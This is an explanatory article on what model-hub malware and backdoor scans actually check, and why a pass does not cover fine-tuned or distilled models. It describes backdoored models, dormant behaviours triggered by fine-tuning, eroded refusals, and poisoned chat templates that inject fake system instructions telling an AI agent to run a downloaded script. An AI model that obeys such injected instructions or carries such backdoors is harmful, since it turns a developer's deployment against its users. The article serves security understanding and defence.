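# Does passing a backdoor scan on a model hub show that a fine-tuned or distilled model is safe?

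## Model hubs, backdoors and what a scan examines

A model hub is a public website where anyone can download trained machine-learning models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosts more than two million models. Developers adapt these models to their own tasks and build them into products. Some hubs also scan the files they host for signs of tampering and show the results beside them. A developer can easily assume that a clean result also covers the finished product, although the scan took place before the developer changed the model.

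### The path of a model

The provider uploads a model, and the developer downloads it and builds on it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, 2026) surveyed 50 providers and 95 developers of language models, whom it calls "producers" and "consumers".

Providers have the most power over what a model does because they choose the training data and method. A developer who downloads the model often sees only the finished files. The hub stores those files and may scan them. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes a hub that can detect a bad model but rarely repairs one, because it lacks the data and computing power. The developer then chooses the data and settings for any further training, decides which tests to run, and either deploys the model or passes it to someone who will. Often no single organisation sees the whole process. NIST (2025), the US standards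 institute, notes that in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications with it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A hub that discovers a fault can delete its own copy, but copies already downloaded remain unchanged.

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces the fine-tuning history of 109,211 models and finds that 42.8% of those used as a base for others had themselves been fine-tuned from another model. Scan results for a model do not automatically carry over to the models fine-tuned from it. Nguyen's team describe a text classifier with over 655,000 downloads, whose files a scanner had flagged for code that could run on loading. Scanners had not covered most of the 24 models that other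 people had fine-tuned from it.

### Weights and how developers change them

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples, measures the gap as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Fine-tuning continues training from the downloaded weights, using the developer's own examples. It takes little compute compared with training from scratch, and the developer may adjust all the weights or only those in some layers.

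In distillation the developer trains a second, usually smaller model, the student, to imitate the downloaded one, the teacher. Chen and colleagues give the usual form of the student's loss:

student loss = task loss + δ × imitation loss

The task loss measures how far the student's answers are from the correct labels. The imitation loss measures how far its outputs or internal features are from the teacher's on the same inputs, and δ sets the weight of this loss. Clean images with correct labels ensure that the task loss pushes the student toward correct answers, but they don't control the imitation loss, which depends on how the provider's teacher model responds to those images.

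Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, say in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter. The rounding changes most weights slightly and involves no new examples.

All three operations leave the developer with a set of weights that nobody had scanned, because it did not exist when the scan ran.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs in photographs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, placed near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues added copies of stop-sign images to the training set with the square pasted on and the label changed to "speed limit". The trained network classified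 ordinary images correctly 89.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions. The model's accuracy on the developer's own validation images, which the attacker never sees, must meet the level the developer demands. On inputs that carry the trigger, its output must differ from that of an honestly trained model. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the validation set contains no images with the yellow-square trigger, so it checks only the first condition.

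Researchers express the strength of a planted behaviour as its attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears ÷ all test inputs) × 100%

Testers measure a backdoor's ASR on inputs that all carry the trigger. If they show the sign network 1,000 stop signs with the yellow square and it classifies 903 of them as speed-limit signs, the ASR is 903 ÷ 1,000 = 90.3%, the rate in the experiment above. This figure needs a baseline, because some errors on triggered images would occur without any attacker. Even the average accuracy of the network without the backdoor fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the square was on the sign.

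### File scans and backdoor scans

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of weights and code that turns the weights into outputs, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Each kind of tampering needs a different kind of scan, and much of the confusion about what a pass means comes from treating the two scans as the same.

A file scan checks a model's files for malware or for code that runs on loading. The usual worry is pickle, a Python file format that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has long used for storing weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the instructions can include running a program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless file that prints a taunt when opened and then returns its data intact. A scanner can read a pickle file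 without running it, list the functions it would call, and flag the suspicious ones. Flagging takes some judgement because code inside a model file is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* observes.

A backdoor scan checks a model's weights or outputs for evidence of a learned backdoor. Gu and colleagues left the architecture of their traffic-sign network unchanged, so the backdoored network performs the same sequence of operations as a clean one and differs only in the values of its weights. Nobody can tell from reading millions of weights that some combination of them responds to yellow squares, so the scanner has to infer the backdoor, for instance by trying to reconstruct a trigger or by looking for oddities in how the model responds.

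A model can pass either scan and fail the other. If the backdoored stop-sign network is stored in a file format that holds only numbers, a file scan correctly finds nothing, because the file is harmless to the computer that opens it. A sign classifier that has no backdoor but whose pickle file contains a malicious command would fail the file scan and pass the backdoor scan. NIST says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that detecting poisoned models, meaning models with a behaviour planted in them, requires new approaches.

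The word "backdoor" on a scan report can mislead. Protect AI, a security firm whose findings Hugging Face incorporates, keeps a database with a threat category called "backdoor", which Nguyen and colleagues describe as covering hidden changes to a model's architecture that respond to a trigger. A developer can learn little from a clean result in that category about a backdoor stored in the weights of a model with an ordinary architecture, as in the stop-sign network.

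### The inference under test

Put as an argument, the reading of a pass as a guarantee has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The released model passed a backdoor scan.
2. The developer's own data, used for fine-tuning or distillation, are clean.
3. Therefore the derived model is safe.

Chen and colleagues also ask whether distillation is guaranteed to produce a student without a backdoor if a hub has verified the teacher as "backdoor-free" and the distillation data are clean. That expectation has some basis. Attackers commonly plant backdoors through training data, so clean data seem protective, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most existing backdoors do not easily survive distillation on a clean dataset. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar belief about fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune the model locally on a dataset they chose, and expect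 that dataset alone to determine how the model changes.

But passing the scan doesn't establish that a model contains nothing planted, and even a model with nothing planted could behave badly after further training. Calling a model safe is also a much larger claim than saying it has no backdoor.

To close those gaps, a pass would have to certify a stated property of a stated object, with a known error rate. The property has to be specific enough for a test to settle. "Safe" is too vague, but "No patch covering less than 5% of the sign makes the network misread more than a tenth of stop signs" would do, at least in principle. The object has to be one particular set of weights. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can identify those weights. The hash changes if even one weight changes, and fine-tuning may change all of them.

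A scan's error rate has two parts: the share of backdoored models it misses, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 upload in 100 has a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 uploads, 10 backdoored models and 9,405 clean ones would pass, so about 1 in 940 passed models would have a backdoor, down from 1 in 100 before the scan. This calculation requires both rates, and the 90% would hold only for the kinds of backdoor it was measured on. Microsoft reports that its own scanner works best on triggers that produce one fixed response and may miss other types.

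Hugging Face lets a provider sign an upload with a cryptographic key, which comes close to a certificate in this sense. The certified property is who made the upload, the certified object is that exact upload, and forgery is very unlikely as long as the key stays secret. According to the hub's documentation, the signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

### How the conclusion can fail

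A scan may miss a backdoor that is already active, and retraining on clean data may then fail to remove it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a developer with a new task would. The resulting network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for one derived from a network without the backdoor, so a developer comparing the two on ordinary images would have picked the backdoored one. When the signs carried the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell only to 70.2%. The original US network had misclassified almost every triggered sign, so retraining had weakened the backdoor considerably but had not removed it.

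A derived model may show a dormant behaviour, meaning one that was planted in the released model but does not appear until the model is fine-tuned or distilled. Chen and colleagues build teacher models that are meant to classify images correctly even when the trigger is present, but students that learn from them on clean data misclassify those images. In the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, the input needs no trigger because fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour. Their language models then begin, for example, to insert a brand name into their answers. A scan that tests how the released model behaves could work flawlessly and still pass such a model. It is harder to establish whether the weights hold some trace that a better scan could detect.

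Providers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken this safeguard, without any attacker. Gloaguen and colleagues measured this effect as a control, using untampered versions of Meta's small Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 4.4% of the harmful requests in their test before fine-tuning. It complied with 42.7% after fine-tuning on programming exercises, and with between 22% and 25% after mathematics problems or medical questions. The 1B version's rate rose from 13.9% to 32.6% after the programming exercises but fell to 8.8% after the medical questions. A backdoor scan of the released model could not have warned of these changes, because the model had no planted backdoor to detect.

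Fine-tuning can activate a planted behaviour or weaken a model's safeguards, and the results can look alike. After training on the same programming exercises, the 3B model that Gloaguen's team had tampered with complied with 89.9% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%, while the untampered version complied with 42.7%. The tampering is obvious from that comparison. But a developer who has only the fine-tuned model, and finds that it complies with half of all harmful requests, cannot tell from that figure whether the provider planted something or the programming exercises alone weakened its safeguards.

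## What model hubs check and what users take a pass to mean

Hugging Face scans every file on its hub for malware. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a new scan starts with each commit, a saved change to the repository that holds a model's files. The file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge, and a warning appears if any file in the repository is unsafe. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 9,544 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found no valid scan result for 685 of them, about 7%.

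Several organisations supply the scanners:

- ClamAV is a free antivirus program. Hugging Face still states in its pickle documentation that ClamAV does not cover attacks through pickle files, but Cisco, which develops the program, has since announced that it detects malicious code in common model formats. Cisco also provides the scanning of every public file on the hub.
- Picklescan lists the functions and other objects that a pickle file would import. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious.
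- JFrog, a software security firm, parses any code it finds inside a model file and looks for malicious uses.
- Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for known ways of abusing pickle and other formats. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes an analysis of the code stored in a file and the paths its execution could take.

According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), the hub shows the most severe verdict that any scanner returned, and labels the model "Safe" if none of them found a problem.

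The organisations claim less than that label suggests. Hugging Face warns that its pickle check is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious models are unmarked. A developer whose script downloads a model by name may never see the mark, which the security firm Trail of Bits describes in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) as a little tag that warns people who browse the hub.

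All these scanners look for harmful code in files. None of their published descriptions includes running the model on an input or searching its weights for learned behaviours.

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle files can run a program when loaded because they can contain two kinds of instruction. An import instruction fetches a function by name from the software installed on the computer, and an invocation instruction calls that function with values from the file. The format needs both because a model may contain objects that only a particular library can rebuild. An attacker can use them to fetch a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a malicious command. The command runs as soon as a developer loads the file, before the model has processed any input.

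A scanner that judges a file by its imports has difficulty telling harmless files from malicious ones, because both can import the same function. Qin and colleagues found that many fine-tuned YOLO object detectors legitimately use a general-purpose Python function while loading, and attackers can use that function too.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to avoid the problem. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a safetensors file holds only weight values, and that independent auditors have reviewed the format. The file has no instructions for importing or calling a function, so an attacker cannot simply add a command to it.

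Developers still often encounter pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found one in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025, often beside a safetensors copy of the same model. The later survey by Qin's team found pickle files in only 9.3% of popular repositories, but it counted only those created in the previous year, which left out older models that people still download. Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found models fine-tuned from Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors.

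Safetensors leaves a backdoor in the weights intact. Nor does the format protect a developer from program code elsewhere in the repository.

Other formats that avoid pickle have proved less safe than they looked. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code when it was loaded. The flaws were in Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for sharing models built with the scikit-learn library. Most involved formats that describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. The loading software turned that description back into working code without enough checks. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

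### What "backdoor detection" covers

Microsoft says it runs four checks on the "highest-visibility models" in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue before release: malware analysis, vulnerability assessment, backdoor detection and model integrity. In a co-written post, Dang, an executive at the security firm HiddenLayer, explains that the firm's scanner performs these checks before an open model joins Microsoft's curated collection.

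Microsoft says its "backdoor detection" looks for evidence such as "arbitrary code execution and network calls". A program hidden in a model file might do those things, but a backdoor in the weights, like the one in the traffic-sign network, does neither.

Microsoft describes the integrity check as an analysis of a model's layers, components and tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold the weights) to detect tampering or corruption. In that description, Microsoft doesn't mention triggers or tests of the model's behavior. If the provider planted the backdoor during the original training, there may be no untampered version to compare the model with.

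Microsoft has a scanner for learned backdoors in language models, but the post that presents it describes the scanning Microsoft offers for high-visibility Foundry models as malware scanning. A separate product, described in Microsoft's *AI model security*, scans for embedded malware, unsafe operators and exposed secrets such as passwords.

Research papers sometimes credit hubs with checking for more than they do. Chen and colleagues write that platforms like Hugging Face increasingly validate the models that providers upload, with backdoor detection as "a crucial component", and they cite the hub's partnership with JFrog. JFrog's publicity makes this an easy mistake. Its announcement warns that attackers are trying to insert "backdoors" into models on Hugging Face, but it means malicious code in the model files. DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* also lists backdoors among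 the threats that the firm scans for, and attributes the firm's advantage over other scanners to decompiling code and tracing how data flows through it. JFrog's documentation describes a scan that first finds models that execute code while loading, then decides whether that code is malicious. Neither step can detect a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary network, because loading those weights executes no code.

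Neither Hugging Face nor Microsoft documents a scan of the learned behaviour of all the models it hosts. Digregorio and colleagues compared Hugging Face with Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub, and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. Their comparison leaves out at least one large hub, Alibaba's ModelScope, which has 80,000 models according to Kellas and colleagues. A hub might also run checks that it has never described, but developers can't know what passing them would mean.

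So for most downloads, users cannot cite a passed backdoor scan as evidence that a derived model is safe, because no backdoor scan was run. The mistake about JFrog does not undermine the experiments by Chen and colleagues, who themselves ran backdoor detectors on their models. The hub they imagine is stricter than the real ones.

### Misses and false alarms in file scanners

File scanners also make mistakes about the code they are designed to find. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues tested three on 715 files: the 685 pickle files without a Hugging Face result, 21 files the hub had labelled "unsafe", and nine examples of attacks. They inspected the first two groups by hand and found nothing malicious.

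| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious files it did not flag | Harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 9 of 9 | 4.2% of those it could scan |
| Picklescan | Qin and colleagues | 7 of 9 | 177 of 697 it could scan (25.4%) |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 9 of 9 | 99.6% of those it could scan |

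Scanners miss malicious models for several reasons. ModelScan relies on a list of dangerous functions, and some malicious models used functions that were not on it. Others fetched the harmful part only during loading, so a scanner that reads the file without running it could not detect it. ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what happens, but it flags only a few kinds of action. In the tests by Qin's team, seven of the nine attacks exploited differences between where a scanner looks for pickle data and where the loading software finds it. None of the three scanners could scan those seven files. ModelScan scanned the other two and passed both.

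The false alarm rates from Qin's team probably overstate what a developer would see on ordinary files, because the team's harmless files were all ones for which the hub had no result or a wrong one. Fickling's rate has a simpler explanation. Its default list of permitted imports is too short for most real models.

The hub's own labels better reflect everyday use. Of the 8,859 popular pickle files for which Qin and colleagues found a Hugging Face result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and 21 "unsafe". All 21 "unsafe" labels were false alarms. Developers who see this many warnings on harmless files may stop reading the warnings. The counts don't show how many malicious files are labelled "safe", because the team manually inspected only the "unsafe" files and those without a result.

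Digregorio and colleagues tested the "Safe" label. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded seven files that would open a command shell when loaded, and four harmless files. The hub labelled four of the seven "Unsafe" and two "Safe". It gave the seventh no final label because one scanner never finished. It also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe".

The two malicious files labeled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which Hugging Face had introduced as a secure way to share models. None of the hub's scanners supported it. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue", JFrog's returned "not a model", and the hub displayed these results as "Safe". A file could therefore be labeled "Safe" even though no scanner had been able to examine it properly. Eleven hand-picked files from 2025 cannot establish an error rate, and the firms may have since added support for Skops.

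Better file scanners are possible. Qin and colleagues built one that uses a language model to analyze what a file does with each suspicious import. On a benchmark they also built, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader takes a different approach and runs only functions on an approved list. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Neither method protects against harmful behavior that the model learned in training.

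### When the check and the loader look at different things

In 2026 the security firm Zafran found a different kind of failure in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation and similar models. Three high-severity flaws let the library run unreviewed code from a downloaded repository despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* traces all three to the library checking the repository at one point and loading the code at another.

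The first flaw let the loader run a file that the check had not recognised as custom code. The second let an attacker change the repository after the check but before the library loaded its code. The third covered several variants, including one in which loading a copy from the developer's own disk skipped the check. Zafran reported the first two in March 2026. On May 1 Hugging Face released version 0.38.0, which fixed the problem by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

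Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented these attacks, because the harmful code was outside the weights.

Fine-tuning leaves a similar gap because the hub scans only the released model. The equivalent remedy is to test the weights the developer will deploy.

### What users believe

There is little direct evidence on how users interpret these labels. The main source is a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, who recruited participants through social media and direct contact without saying that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the researchers analysed responses from the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field and nine gave cybersecurity.

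Thirty-nine of the 53 (73.6%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. The 53 were not a random sample of developers, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

The survey also measured how much a reassuring name affects people. Participants saw short programs that loaded a model and rated their comfort from 1 to 10. Two programs used Keras and differed only in whether a setting called "safe mode" was on. Two others used PyTorch, one with and one without a setting that loads only the weights.

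| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras "safe mode" | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights only | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

More than 90% of the participants from outside cybersecurity were not concerned about code execution when safe mode was on. Yet Digregorio and colleagues had found ways to run code with safe mode on. The Keras developers fixed the reported flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

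This is good evidence that security labels raise confidence, and that the word "safe" can raise it too far. The answers about hubs are harder to interpret. Scanning does catch some malicious files, so developers can reasonably feel somewhat more comfortable with a hub that scans without believing that a scan guarantees safety. The researchers call their results indicative rather than representative. They asked about the security of loading a model, so the answers don't show whether developers think a "Safe" label rules out a learned backdoor, or whether they think the label still applies to a model they have fine-tuned.

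The same uncertainty arises when a model has not been scanned. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ng (2025) noted that an open model in the company's catalogue had not been scanned and asked whether this meant it was not safe to use. The site identified Ng as a Microsoft employee.

### Signatures and provenance records

A developer can also use the signatures on Hugging Face to check who made a model and whether anyone has changed it since. A provider signs a commit with a private key, a secret number that only the provider should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

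A valid signature protects a developer against an impostor who uploads a model under a trusted company's name or an intruder who replaces the file later, but not against a provider who plants a backdoor and then signs the model, because that signature is also valid. Hugging Face advises that developers can fairly safely trust a file if they know and trust the person who signed it. But even an honest provider may have unknowingly fine-tuned someone else's backdoored model.

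A provenance record adds the model's history, including the base model, the training data and the software the provider used. If the provider signs the record, a developer can confirm who made these claims, but not that they are true or complete.

A released model's signature does not cover a fine-tuned version, but the developer of that version can sign it and record which released model it came from. If someone later finds a backdoor in the released model, these records will help identify the derived models that may have inherited it. Only tests of those models can show whether they did.

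## What has been found on model hubs

The widest search for malicious models so far covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). By the next day, the five models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were in GGUF, a file format for language models that people run on their own computers. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the scan found a malicious model in about 1 in 45,000 of the repositories where it could have found one of this kind.

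This count comes from one researcher, who used their own tool. Without running the model, the tool looks for data hidden in parts of the file that loading software ignores, and for suspicious instructions in the chat template. A chat template is a short program, stored with the model, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The tool does not examine what the model learned in training, so it would have counted a GGUF model with a backdoor only in its weights as clean.

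### Why the totals differ

Other large counts vary widely. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran their own scanner for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Protect AI had found "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models by April 2025. *Canary*, a 2026 audit of chat templates in GGUF models, lists 24 as malicious.

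| Count | Examined | What it counted | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | over 705,000 models | models with malicious code | 91 | 0.013% |
| Protect AI | 1.41 million repositories | models with any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 3.7% |
| *Canary* | 185,000 GGUF models | dangerous chat templates | 24 | 0.013% |
| Düzgün | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | models judged malicious | 5 | 0.002% |

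Protect AI's share is nearly 300 times that of Zhao's team, mostly because the two count different things. Protect AI treats any code that a model file can run as unsafe, because attackers can make harmful code look harmless. It therefore counts models that only need a custom function to load as well as models that steal passwords. Zhao and colleagues tried to follow what the code does, and counted models that, for example, opened a remote connection to the attacker or took saved browser passwords. The total of 352,000 in Protect AI's announcement is the number of issues, about seven per affected model.

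Many models with warnings are harmless. JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face then marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. More than 28,000 others were labeled "suspicious", including a legitimate model with three million downloads a month. JFrog sells a competing scanner and has an incentive to discredit others, but the hand checks by Qin's team support its finding. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*, a news report on an earlier JFrog study, says that about 100 models contained harmful code but that the researchers considered only ten truly malicious. Most of the rest were proofs of concept.

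Different scanners also flag different models. In an early count of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions that can run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those as unsafe.

In January 2026 Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, collected the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models, reduced them to roughly 50 distinct ones worth reading, found nothing malicious, and called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited". By November Düzgün had found attackers using it. Part of the difference may reflect a real increase in attacks, but the methods also differed. Hodgkinson's scanner read only the first part of each file, which holds the template, and could not have detected a program hidden later in the file. The gap between *Canary*'s 24 and Düzgün's five is harder to explain. *Canary* calls its findings "review prompts, not verdicts",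 and one of the templates it describes came from a repository with "test" in its name, so some of the 24 may be experiments.

A single campaign can far exceed all of these totals if the count includes more than models. Days after Düzgün's scan, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages for hosted demos) that led visitors toward password-stealing software disguised as game cheats. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the attackers also made at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty.

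By the stricter definitions, well under 1 in 1,000 models on the hub contain malicious files. A developer's risk per download could differ from this rate, because attackers choose names that people are likely to search for.

### A model that became dangerous after upload

Two of Düzgün's five models came from an account named Mir2k. Each file contained a working language model and, in a part that loading software never reads, a program that would give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. At first nothing in the file started that program, so someone could load the model and chat with it normally without running the program.

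On 26 November Mir2k changed the chat templates of both models. The new templates made the models begin their answers with a command and ask the user to run it. Running it would start the hidden program.

黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, a Hong Kong news report, says that the first versions were clean and that Mir2k added the danger later. In Düzgün's original account, the program was in the files from the start and only the template changed. If the early files had been clean, no scan of them could have found a threat. Since they already contained the program, a thorough file scan could have caught it before it was usable, although a test of the model's behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

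Each change starts a new scan, so the second version would have received its own verdict. But a developer who read the first verdict and later downloaded the model again by name would have received a different file from the one that verdict covered. Specifying the exact version by its hash prevents this.

The attack did not involve the weights, so a backdoor scan of them would have given the same result before and after 26 November, and that result could have been correct both times. Dormant behaviours also need a second step before they do harm, but the developer takes that step unknowingly.

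The other three models, from an account called timdedid, are more like the stop-sign network. When the user's message contained a particular phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. That fits the definition of a backdoor, but the trigger is in the template, and the network has learned nothing unusual. A developer who fine-tuned one of these models would keep the backdoor, even with clean training data, unless they replaced the template.

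### Popular repositories with malware in them

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account named Open-OSS soon published a copycat repository, with a description taken almost word for word from the original. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copycat included a script that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows. Users who followed the setup instructions would run this script.

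The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look legitimate. Hugging Face then disabled access to the repository. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories with a similar script, several of them named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

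A model's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. Developers sometimes assume that one of thousands of users would have noticed a problem, but in the Privacy Filter case the apparent users may not have been real. Even real users would be unlikely to notice a learned backdoor.

A repository with many downloads may not contain a model at all. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a campaign in the autumn of 2026, in which the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no neural network. It held a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner on the servers of users who had allowed the repository's code to run. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog did not flag it. Pluto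 warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, and the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000.

None of these repositories are among the five Düzgün found, because that scan looked for GGUF files. After the hub removed the first group of Qwen2 fakes, the attacker uploaded 19 more within days.

### Backdoors in learned weights

All the confirmed attacks above used program code or chat templates. Outside research demonstrations, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a provider planting a backdoor in the learned weights of a model on a public hub.

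Some publicly released models behave in ways that resemble a malicious backdoor. The Gaperon language models respond to learned triggers, but *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* explains that their makers deliberately trained in harmless triggers for safety research. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B among its suspect models, to test whether they censor politically sensitive topics. Such censorship would be a conditional behaviour in public weights, but anyone who asks about the topic can observe it, whereas a backdoor normally depends on a pattern that only the attacker knows. Whether it counts as a backdoor depends on the definition, much as with "unsafe" files.

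One explanation for the lack of cases is that such backdoors are rare because attackers have easier options. Malware in a repository can steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency as soon as someone runs it, while a learned backdoor is useful to an attacker only if a developer deploys the model and the attacker can then get the trigger into its input. In most known campaigns, the attackers were after credentials or money, which fits this explanation.

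Difficulty is unlikely to stop attackers, though. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that users merge into a larger model. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of these adapters, and users often deploy them after a quick check at most. A provider could also pass on a backdoor unknowingly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes Microsoft's scanner for language models, points out that attackers can plant poisoned documents on the web, where developers collect training data.

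The other explanation is that nobody is looking in a way that would find them. None of the hub-wide counts examined learned behaviour, which takes far more work than reading a file. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), every earlier published method for finding an unknown trigger has to run the suspect model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner generates 510 outputs from each model before searching them for a trigger. Running that step on just the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files would generate about 115 million outputs. The researchers designed the scanner with public repositories in mind, but the experiments they describe used models they had poisoned themselves.

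False alarms add work because someone has to investigate each one. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a scanner that marked all 17 clean models in its tests as "suspicious". A hub-wide search with that scanner would flag nearly every model.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much searching it would take to show that learned backdoors are rare. Suppose a team picks n models at random and checks them with a detector that never misses. If a share p of all models has a backdoor, the chance of finding none is

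(1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector misses no backdoors, the chance that it finds none in n randomly chosen models falls to 5% when the share of models with backdoors is about 3/n. Only models whose weights were examined count toward n. A team that checked 3,000 models this way and found nothing could therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. On a hub with 3,273,389 repositories, up to about 3,270 could still have one. If the detector missed half of all backdoors, the limit would double. No one seems to have published such a limit for any hub.

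The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that learned backdoors are rare. The argument from motive is somewhat stronger, but it applies mainly to criminals who want quick money. An attacker with a particular target might accept a long wait and would have good reason to avoid the conspicuous tactics that exposed the campaigns above. Pluto Security, for instance, discovered the first Qwen2 fakes through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account.

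Dormant behaviours would be even harder to find in practice, because they would first appear on the computers of developers who had just trained the model on their own data. They would probably suspect the new data or settings first, and might fix the problem without reporting it to the hub.

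## How well backdoor detectors perform in tests

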